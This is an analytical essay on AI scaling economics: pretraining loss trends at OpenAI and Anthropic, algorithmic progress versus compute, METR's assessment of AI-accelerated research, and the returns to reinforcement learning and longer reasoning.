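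Anthropic's curve is straighter. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell at about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. This exaggerates the change because it compares a release date with the date of an internal model, which customers would get later. Between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, both available outside Anthropic, the rate was about 0.031 a year, or one and a half times the rate before Mythos Preview.

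METR reached a similar view in an update to its analysis. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to METR, part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This makes a sevenfold acceleration across the whole industry unlikely, and makes it more likely that something specific to OpenAI caused most of the contrast.

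### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

gw offers the least exotic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as many people in the field already knew. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to the bend in METR's chart. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four, so OpenAI had time for one or more larger runs after it had fixed its problems. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

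More compute could account for the whole fall, depending on the floor. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take this much more compute:

| Assumed floor | Increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 times |
| 0.6 | 36 times |
| 0.7 | about 900 times |

At the industry's usual rate of fivefold a year, compute would have grown about 56-fold in the two and a half years between the models. If the floor is 0.6 or lower, a company that delayed this increase and then made it all at once could have produced the whole fall without better methods. But if the floor is 0.7, compute cannot be the main cause of the fall.

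The backlog of research in gw's explanation can be used only once, so when it runs out, the loss should go back to falling slowly. The company can repeat the other part, the increase in compute, for as long as it can pay for more chips.

If AI systems have sped up research itself, the fast decline could continue or accelerate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) offers some support for this, reporting that METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. But a doubling at one company could explain only a small part of a sevenfold change at another. Pachocki's post suggests that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which implies that the largest effect is still to come.

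As nostalgebraist argues, AI assistance may not explain even Anthropic's faster progress on tests. OpenAI's progress sped up similarly in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to help much, so Anthropic's speed-up might be the effect of starting large-scale RL training later. This is a good objection to arguments based on test scores, but it doesn't apply to the loss. Companies measure loss before RL training starts, so the faster decline in Anthropic's loss in 2026 must have another cause.

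A change in training data could also have lowered OpenAI's loss by more than it improved the models in general. The test text is code, and a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, will predict that text better even if it has learned nothing new about history or medicine. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that developers still have to get right. If engineers wrote much of the test code recently, using new software libraries, older models would do badly on it partly because OpenAI trained them before those libraries existed.

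According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A small sample could be unusually easy or hard, but because every model is tested on the same text, that would shift all the losses together and leave the order and the bend mostly intact. A sample unlike code in general would be a bigger problem. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change can't explain the fall in 2026, but it may have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the bend look sharper.

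Differences in how developers finish a training run, such as how they reduce the learning rate, could matter more. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer under a limit on how low its loss may go could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. It could do this by changing how it finishes the run, adding other training objectives or leaving the test data in an unfamiliar format. OpenAI had no such limit to evade, but the same choices could have varied between its models for ordinary reasons.

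Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, though it comes from a different company and different text. This is the best evidence that the steepening in OpenAI's curve isn't purely an artefact, but it is much weaker evidence for the factor of seven. A delayed increase in compute combined with a backlog of research fits OpenAI's record better than the other available explanations, because it accounts for both the flat years and the steep one. AI assistance and better data may also have contributed, but a single curve isn't enough to separate their effects.

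### Why the ECI shows no matching break

The ECI stayed on its straight line, and METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows no break in early 2026 either. If OpenAI's base models suddenly began improving several times faster, one might expect its test scores to do the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the ECI's speed-up in 2024 roughly coincided with a growing focus on RL. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time.

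METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that Techkoll summarizes. Loss measures how well a base model predicts one token at a time. On a test, a finished model can write many tokens before it answers, and some models use those tokens more effectively than others. The ECI and the MCI allow models to do this, so a model that makes better use of its output can score higher even if its loss has hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the balance between better prediction and better use of output has varied over time among OpenAI's models. Presumably, the company's gains came mostly from better use of output in 2024 and 2025, and more from better prediction in 2026.

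OpenAI's o3 fits this account well. It has nearly the same loss as GPT-4o, 0.902 compared with 0.904, but scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, 22 points higher. The account does not explain why the ECI kept to a straight line while the loss fell seven times as fast. For that to happen, progress in using output must have slowed at about the same time, and by about enough to offset the faster fall in loss. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from RL to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that it did. METR presents the note as a hypothesis and says that it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

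The factor of seven may overstate how much there is to explain. If part of the fall in loss came from training on more code like OpenAI's own, that part should not have raised scores on general tests. The ECI also has no fixed relationship to loss, so there is no reason to expect a sevenfold change in one to produce a sevenfold change in the other.

### The missing compute

Measuring returns from either record requires the training compute of each model. A fall of 0.15 in loss is an excellent return on twice the compute but a mediocre one on a thousand times as much. The only figure Anthropic has given is an upper bound. According to 机器之心, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in many cases far less. That bound is less than five times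 the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023.

McCandlish's figure suggests that larger final runs were not the main reason Anthropic's loss fell, though "most" allows for exceptions, which may include the largest models. Kaplan goes further, saying in 机器之心's account that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in ability and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need so much of it. A company could therefore spend several times more each year while its final runs hardly grew.

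Even a full list of losses and compute would not show whether the trend has held, because each new model also differs from the last in its data, design and training methods. Testing the trend requires several models of different sizes, trained with the same recipe and tested on the same text. Developers train such series to plan their largest models, and could publish one for a current recipe along with the loss it predicted for the final run. If the final run's loss were much higher than predicted, that would be evidence that the trend had stopped holding.

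## How much of the gain comes from compute and how much from better methods

Developers can improve a model by training it with more compute or by using the compute more efficiently, and they do both for most new models. By the usual estimates, better methods account for somewhat less than half of the combined growth. That share is less certain than it looks because the most important methods save more compute in larger training runs. Part of the gain therefore comes from scale and method together, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

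### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. If 2026 methods need a third as much compute as 2025 methods to reach a given loss, a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 2026 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 terms.

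Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold. The two factors multiply, so neither has an obvious share of the 12, but their logarithms add:

ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3

2.485 = 1.386 + 1.099

On this logarithmic scale, better methods account for 44% of the growth (1.099 ÷ 2.485). With the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute. Reaching that level would take 2.8 years if compute grew fourfold a year and methods didn't improve, but 1.6 years if better methods raised the growth in effective compute to 12-fold a year.

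The split between compute and methods depends heavily on the growth estimates used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year and the gain from methods at two- to sixfold. Methods would therefore account for 30% to 53% of the combined growth, so either could be the larger contributor.

### Estimating progress in methods

Training compute can be counted, but progress in methods has to be inferred from results. One approach is to take the losses of many models from different years and fit a scaling law that includes publication date as a variable. If later models reach lower losses than their size and data would predict, researchers attribute the difference to better methods.

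*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of English text, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This is a gain of 2.8-fold a year (1.8- to 5.3-fold). The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) put the total gain from methods in that study at about 22,000-fold, while compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, methods supplied 38% of the combined gain.

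Newer models also tend to be larger, so the statistical fit in this approach can't easily separate the effect of date from the effect of size. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

Newer estimates are higher but rougher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched the test results of earlier ones with less training compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because few models allow the comparison. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumors of tenfold annual gains, which would be 59% of the growth if compute grows fivefold. Test results also reflect everything done after pretraining, so a figure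 based on them should be higher than one based on loss.

### Methods that save more in larger runs

A single annual rate assumes that a new method saves the same factor in every run, large or small. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning that the saving grows with the size of the run. This happens when the loss falls faster with compute under the new method than under the old one. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as C^−a under the old method and as C^−b under the new one, with b larger than a. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs an amount proportional to C^(b/a), so

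saving ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

With hypothetical exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the compute saving grows as C^0.25, so a method that saves a factor of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP would save a factor of 20 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods in two sets of experiments. In the first, they changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the way it represents word order or the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, an earlier type of neural network for language. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers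 and designs that use only some of their parameters for each token brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

In the second set, they trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. By contrast, a Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 gained from scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements seem to reduce the compute needed by a constant factor.

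Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023:

| Change in method | Saving at that scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the 2020 to the 2022 advice on dividing compute | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that save a constant factor | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

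The 2022 advice to increase data as fast as model size is also scale-dependent. It makes little difference in small runs, but its advantage over the old advice grows with the size of the run. Scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in the exponents.

Those exponents are the weak point. A model with 29 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the table extrapolates across around five orders of magnitude. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found scaling laws fitted to small models unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still supply most of the gain when the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But they acknowledge that researchers have spent years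 tuning large Transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, which might scale better than they appear to. The exact multiples deserve little trust, but the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported because it already shows up within the measured range.

Ord claims, in an essay that Forethought hosts, that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the scaling law. His claim fits the improvements to the Transformer since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not the Transformer itself.

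### Why the division is not unique

Suppose a developer trains a larger model every year, always with the same design, a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, its efficiency would stay at a constant factor of two, so measured progress would be zero. The 63% comes from growing compute, which increases the design's advantage over the LSTM without any new ideas.

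Even with a recent reference point, the same gain can be divided between compute and methods in more than one way. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute has grown tenfold. The new methods save a factor of 3.3 if the company compares them with the old ones at the larger scale, but 2.5 if it trains a small model with the new methods on 10²⁵ FLOP, which the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match.

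| Where the company compares the methods | Credit to methods | Credit to scale | Methods' share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2026 compute | 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 52% |
| At 2025 compute | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 40% |

The factors in each row multiply to ten, and both rows are correct. In the second row, scale accounts for a factor of 4 even though compute only tripled, because the new methods made the extra compute more useful. Davidson wants to know what methods would have achieved if compute had stopped growing, and the second row is the better guide to that.

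Davidson guesses that companies compare successive models every few months, so compute has little time to grow between comparisons and the two answers stay close. The problem is much larger for estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold gain. Some of the gain they attribute to ideas is a return to scale. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. It might also make good ideas harder to find, since a method that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

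### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger is always better, which she calls a decades-old debate in computer science. Drawing on progress in methods, her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Among her examples are Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models.

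She attributes much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute. They include training on instructions paired with good answers, letting a model reason in writing before it answers, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

The examples show clearly that the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence about compute. Llama 3 8B has about 1/22 of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Better methods and data therefore have to account for Llama doing better with about 5 times less compute, which is a much smaller gap than the 22-fold difference in parameters.

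When a small new model beats a large old one, the two differ in methods as well as size, so the comparison can't show whether size still helps. When methods are held fixed, size does help. The larger Llama 3.1 models, for example, score higher on the ECI than the smallest. Better methods raise the ability reached at every level of compute, so a new model can beat an old one trained with far more compute, even though adding compute improves results with either set of methods. Some small models also depend on the compute used to train large ones, because they are distilled from them. Hooker's argument is strong against predicting ability from size alone and against paying for size when a better method is available, but it doesn't show that the next increase in compute will add nothing.

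### The falling price of a fixed score

The cost of using a model of a given ability has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train one. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary for Epoch AI, gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Reaching that score cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004.

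Estimates of how fast the cost of reaching a given score falls vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual declines between 10-fold and 1,000-fold, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a second. Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows after a score is first reached, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

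The 13-fold decline is a fall in the price of using models, which depends on chips, on the software that runs the models and on profit margins. It therefore measures neither the return on training compute nor the rate of algorithmic progress. Lu warns that a fall in the price of use is not directly comparable to a gain in training efficiency. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, cheaper chips account for only 16% of the decline on a logarithmic scale. Some of the saving may even come from spending more on training, as when a developer trains a small model for much longer than is compute-optimal.

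The decline also concerns scores that some model has already reached. A developer deciding on its next training run needs to know the cost of exceeding them, and the cost of the largest runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. The cost of matching last year's best score can fall close to zero even as each new record costs more than the one before. Someone who mainly wants last year's abilities will then see high returns, while the company paying for the next model may not.

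### Anthropic's faster progress

If AI systems help researchers find better methods, algorithmic progress may be faster in the future than past rates suggest. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though AI companies give it access to their models.

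METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the central estimate as about 1.9 times, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. The result also depends on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and Lorica notes that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times.

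METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though outsiders had suspected it might be. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, speculated that the model took about 10²⁷ FLOP and belonged to a new, larger class. If its compute was above Anthropic's usual trend, the jump in ability would be temporary. METR could check this directly because Anthropic gave it internal data on training compute, including pretraining and RL.

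Outsiders cannot repeat METR's check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. The doubling is therefore easier to assess than its cause.

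For overall progress to become twice as fast, methods would have to improve at much more than twice their earlier rate. In the example with fourfold growth in compute and threefold gains from methods, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means 144-fold (12²) growth a year. With compute still growing fourfold, methods would have to supply the other 36-fold, which is 3.3 times their earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which implies that methods supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth.

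Cotra then estimates how much more research labor this would take. New methods need experiments as well as researchers, and if the two matter equally, tripling the rate with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labor. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labor about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about 12-fold, but people often misjudge their own productivity. The model behind the tenfold figure is also very simple.

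The speed-up may also have a cause other than AI assistance. Anthropic may have started large-scale RL training later than its competitors and been partly catching up, which would fit the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 is also consistent with this explanation.

The two explanations imply different rates of progress in 2027. A company can adopt large-scale RL only once, so if that explains the speed-up, its pace should eventually settle, whereas AI assistance should grow as the models improve. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, which is evidence against a single step, but the change is small and based on a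 few models from one company.

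## Returns to reinforcement learning and to longer thinking

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores far above GPT-4o, although their base models predict text about equally well. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning (RL) and the long written reasoning that RL teaches. These gains took little compute at first because RL began as a tiny part of training. Whether further gains are worthwhile depends on how much RL compute they require and how much the longer reasoning costs each time someone uses the model. There is little public data on either.

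### What a model learns from one attempt

In GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the model makes several attempts at a task that a program can check, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 3 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is about 0.19. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the three successful attempts more likely and the tokens in the other 13 less likely. Each success gets more weight than each failure because it is 0.81 above the average, while a failure is only 0.19 below it. The score doesn't show which of the thousands of tokens in an attempt led to its success or failure.

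If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. If the chance of success is p, a pass-or-fail result carries this much information on average:

information = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits if it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.01 bits if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

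Pretraining provides a correct answer at every token. Suppose reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a model with N parameters on an attempt of 10,000 tokens. Generating the attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token and learning from it takes about 6N, so the model gets at most 1 bit of information from about 80,000N FLOP. The same compute would cover about 13,000 tokens of pretraining text, which contain about 38,000 bits at Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats (2.84 bits) per token. This is consistent with the estimate in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

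The ratio exaggerates the difference in useful learning. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, about 92% of that loss is irreducible, so most of the 38,000 bits are details of the text that no model could predict. The single bit from RL is about something the developer wants, if the grader is right. Good graders are also an expense. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments (tasks with a way to score them), according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

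RL also changes how a model uses inference compute. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a hard problem may need more computation than a short answer allows. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it can use each result in the next step. Attempts in which it checks its work or drops a failed approach succeed more often, so RL makes these behaviors more common without anyone writing examples of them. In one comparison that Ord cites, the reasoning model could productively use chains of thought about 30 times as long as the base model's. The extra length contributed much more to the gain than the improvement at a fixed length did.

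### The same loss with different scores

Pretraining loss, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on the RL stage. OpenAI's models show how much this leaves out:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller gap of the same kind. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's general conclusion that large-scale RL greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss.

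Earlier models gained 8 or 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o would take roughly 280 to 560 times the compute. Ord suggests that RL may have added only about a tenth to the cost of training o3, which would make the return on training compute excellent. RL need not account for all 22 points, though Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits it with much of the gain. Part of the cost also comes when the model is used, because o3 writes many more tokens per answer than GPT-4o.

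A wider comparison suggests that post-training accounts for a large share of open models' progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* predicts the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from the loss of the base model and the release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) did not come from lower loss. That half includes everything done after pretraining, such as distillation from stronger models, so RL alone probably accounts for less. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

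### How Ord reads the o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI's launch charts for o1 plot its score on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, against RL compute in one chart and inference compute in the other. OpenAI had removed the numbers from both logarithmic compute axes, and Ord reads each as covering a factor of 100. A later chart, from the launch of o3, shows RL training for both models:

| Chart | Increase in compute | Change in AIME score |
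|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100-fold | 20% to 80% |
| o1, RL | 100-fold | 33% to 66% |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% |

The RL line for o1 is about half as steep as the inference line, so an equal gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or about 10,000 times the RL compute. More generally,

RL multiple = (inference multiple)²

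Ord finds that ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as letting the model write roughly three times (√10) as many tokens. He bases this on charts that compare o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much RL training. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, which would fit another tenfold increase, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL compute GPT-5 used.

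If the charts show what they appear to show, the figure of 10,000 is reasonably stable across methods of calculation. Extending the two RL lines with scores in percentage points gives about 4,300 from the o1 chart and 7,400 from the o3 chart. Using the odds of a correct answer instead, to allow for scores flattening near 0% and 100%, gives about 11,000 and 4,500, respectively. But all four numbers come from one company's results on one mathematics contest, and an outsider had to guess the scale of two of the three charts.

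Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. He cites estimates by Jones and by Epoch AI that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Squaring this gives a millionfold increase in RL compute to match the same jump. Squaring magnifies any error in the inference estimate. If that figure were 300, the RL figure would be 90,000.

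### Why the first gains were cheap

These ratios sound terrible, but Ord calls RL a good deal so far, because companies started with so little of it. Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit of compute and each tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
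| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had reached the third row. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. By his estimate, the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, but the next millionfold increase would raise the total cost about a millionfold. xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data center with five data centers of the same size, and use five years of the world's electricity.

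He concludes that RL is close to its practical limit and that inference is the remaining way to turn compute into ability. Inference costs money every time a model is used, so he expects longer timelines and less progress from compute than many people do.

A developer may still have good reason to go beyond cheap RL, because more RL can reduce inference costs. Under Ord's square rule, ten times the RL compute gives the same score with about a third of the tokens, a saving of 68%. Moving from 0.1 to 1 in the table costs 0.9 units, which pays for itself if the model's lifetime inference would otherwise cost more than 1.3 units. Moving from 1 to 10 costs 9 units and pays for itself above about 13. OpenAI may have spent around ten times as much on inference as on final training runs in 2025. If so, the first step easily paid for itself and the second came close to breaking even. This estimate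 is rough because it treats all inference as reasoning by one model, but it shows that the right amount of RL depends on how many people use the model.

Progress did not slow in the year after Ord's essay. The best ECI scores stayed close to their trend line, and Anthropic's models improved faster than before. This doesn't cleanly test his claim about RL, because he also assumed that growth in pretraining had stalled. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes the same assumption, but pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, at least at OpenAI.

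### Whether better methods change the slope

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that when a model can already solve a task given enough tokens, using more inference is often more efficient than doing more RL. But it advises treating the figure of 10,000 with caution, because the charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes.

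The stronger objection is that the slope can change. Epoch AI points to a published comparison in which an improved RL method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled and nothing else changed, it would match the slope for inference, and 100 times the RL compute would produce the gain that Ord says takes 10,000 times. However, the comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, and OpenAI may already have been using something better than GRPO. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to save RL compute while it was such a small part of the total cost.

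Its other argument is that the inference users pay for quickly gets cheaper at a given level of ability. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI put the general decline in cost at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and Roodman's later estimate was 13-fold. At 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. This is a good answer to the worry that longer reasoning will stay expensive, though each new level of ability may still cost a lot when it first appears.

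### S-shaped returns

The charts for o1 and o3 show nearly straight lines, which Ord takes to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted such curves directly, because they found them more stable than power laws for RL. Their formula for the pass rate R at RL compute C is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

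R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A and 1 for B, the curve looks like this:

| RL compute | Pass rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 24% | |
| C_mid | 40% | 16 |
| 10 × C_mid | 56% | 16 |
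| 100 × C_mid | 60% | 3 |

This model stops improving at 60%, so it would keep failing many of the problems however long the same training continued. That makes the flattening more significant than it would be near 100%. A better method can either raise that ceiling or reach it with less compute, and a short run may not show which it does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, says that developers often confuse these two kinds of improvement. Separating them should let a developer predict the results of a large run from an early part that uses little compute.

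To fit the curves, Khatri and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Model size made the largest difference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that a model that routes each token through about 17 billion of its parameters surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. Pretraining and RL are therefore partly complementary. A stronger base model succeeds more often, learns more from each attempt and can make further RL worth paying for. Ord's separate totals for pretraining and RL don't capture this interaction.

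*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) compared the S-shaped formula with a simpler one in which the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Both fitted the observed training runs almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears only with more compute than most researchers can afford, so data from before it give little indication of how high it will be. Predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but those for coding and planning were more erratic. Ord's argument depends on extrapolating by factors of thousands or more.

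The held-out problems in Khatri and colleagues' tests also resemble the training problems, so their curves measure returns on the kind of task the model practiced. To settle the dispute over slopes, a developer could train one base model with several amounts of RL compute and test each version at several fixed token budgets, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. No leading company has published a full set of these results, which would show how much RL improves the model at a given length of reasoning, how much it extends the length at which more reasoning still helps, and whether either gain is flattening.

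### What an agent costs per hour

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, but METR doesn't limit spending to what a customer would find sensible. It lets each model keep working until its performance stops improving. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, asks whether the longer horizons come from larger and larger spending. He defines an agent's hourly cost as

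hourly cost = cost of a task at the 50% time horizon ÷ length of the horizon in human hours

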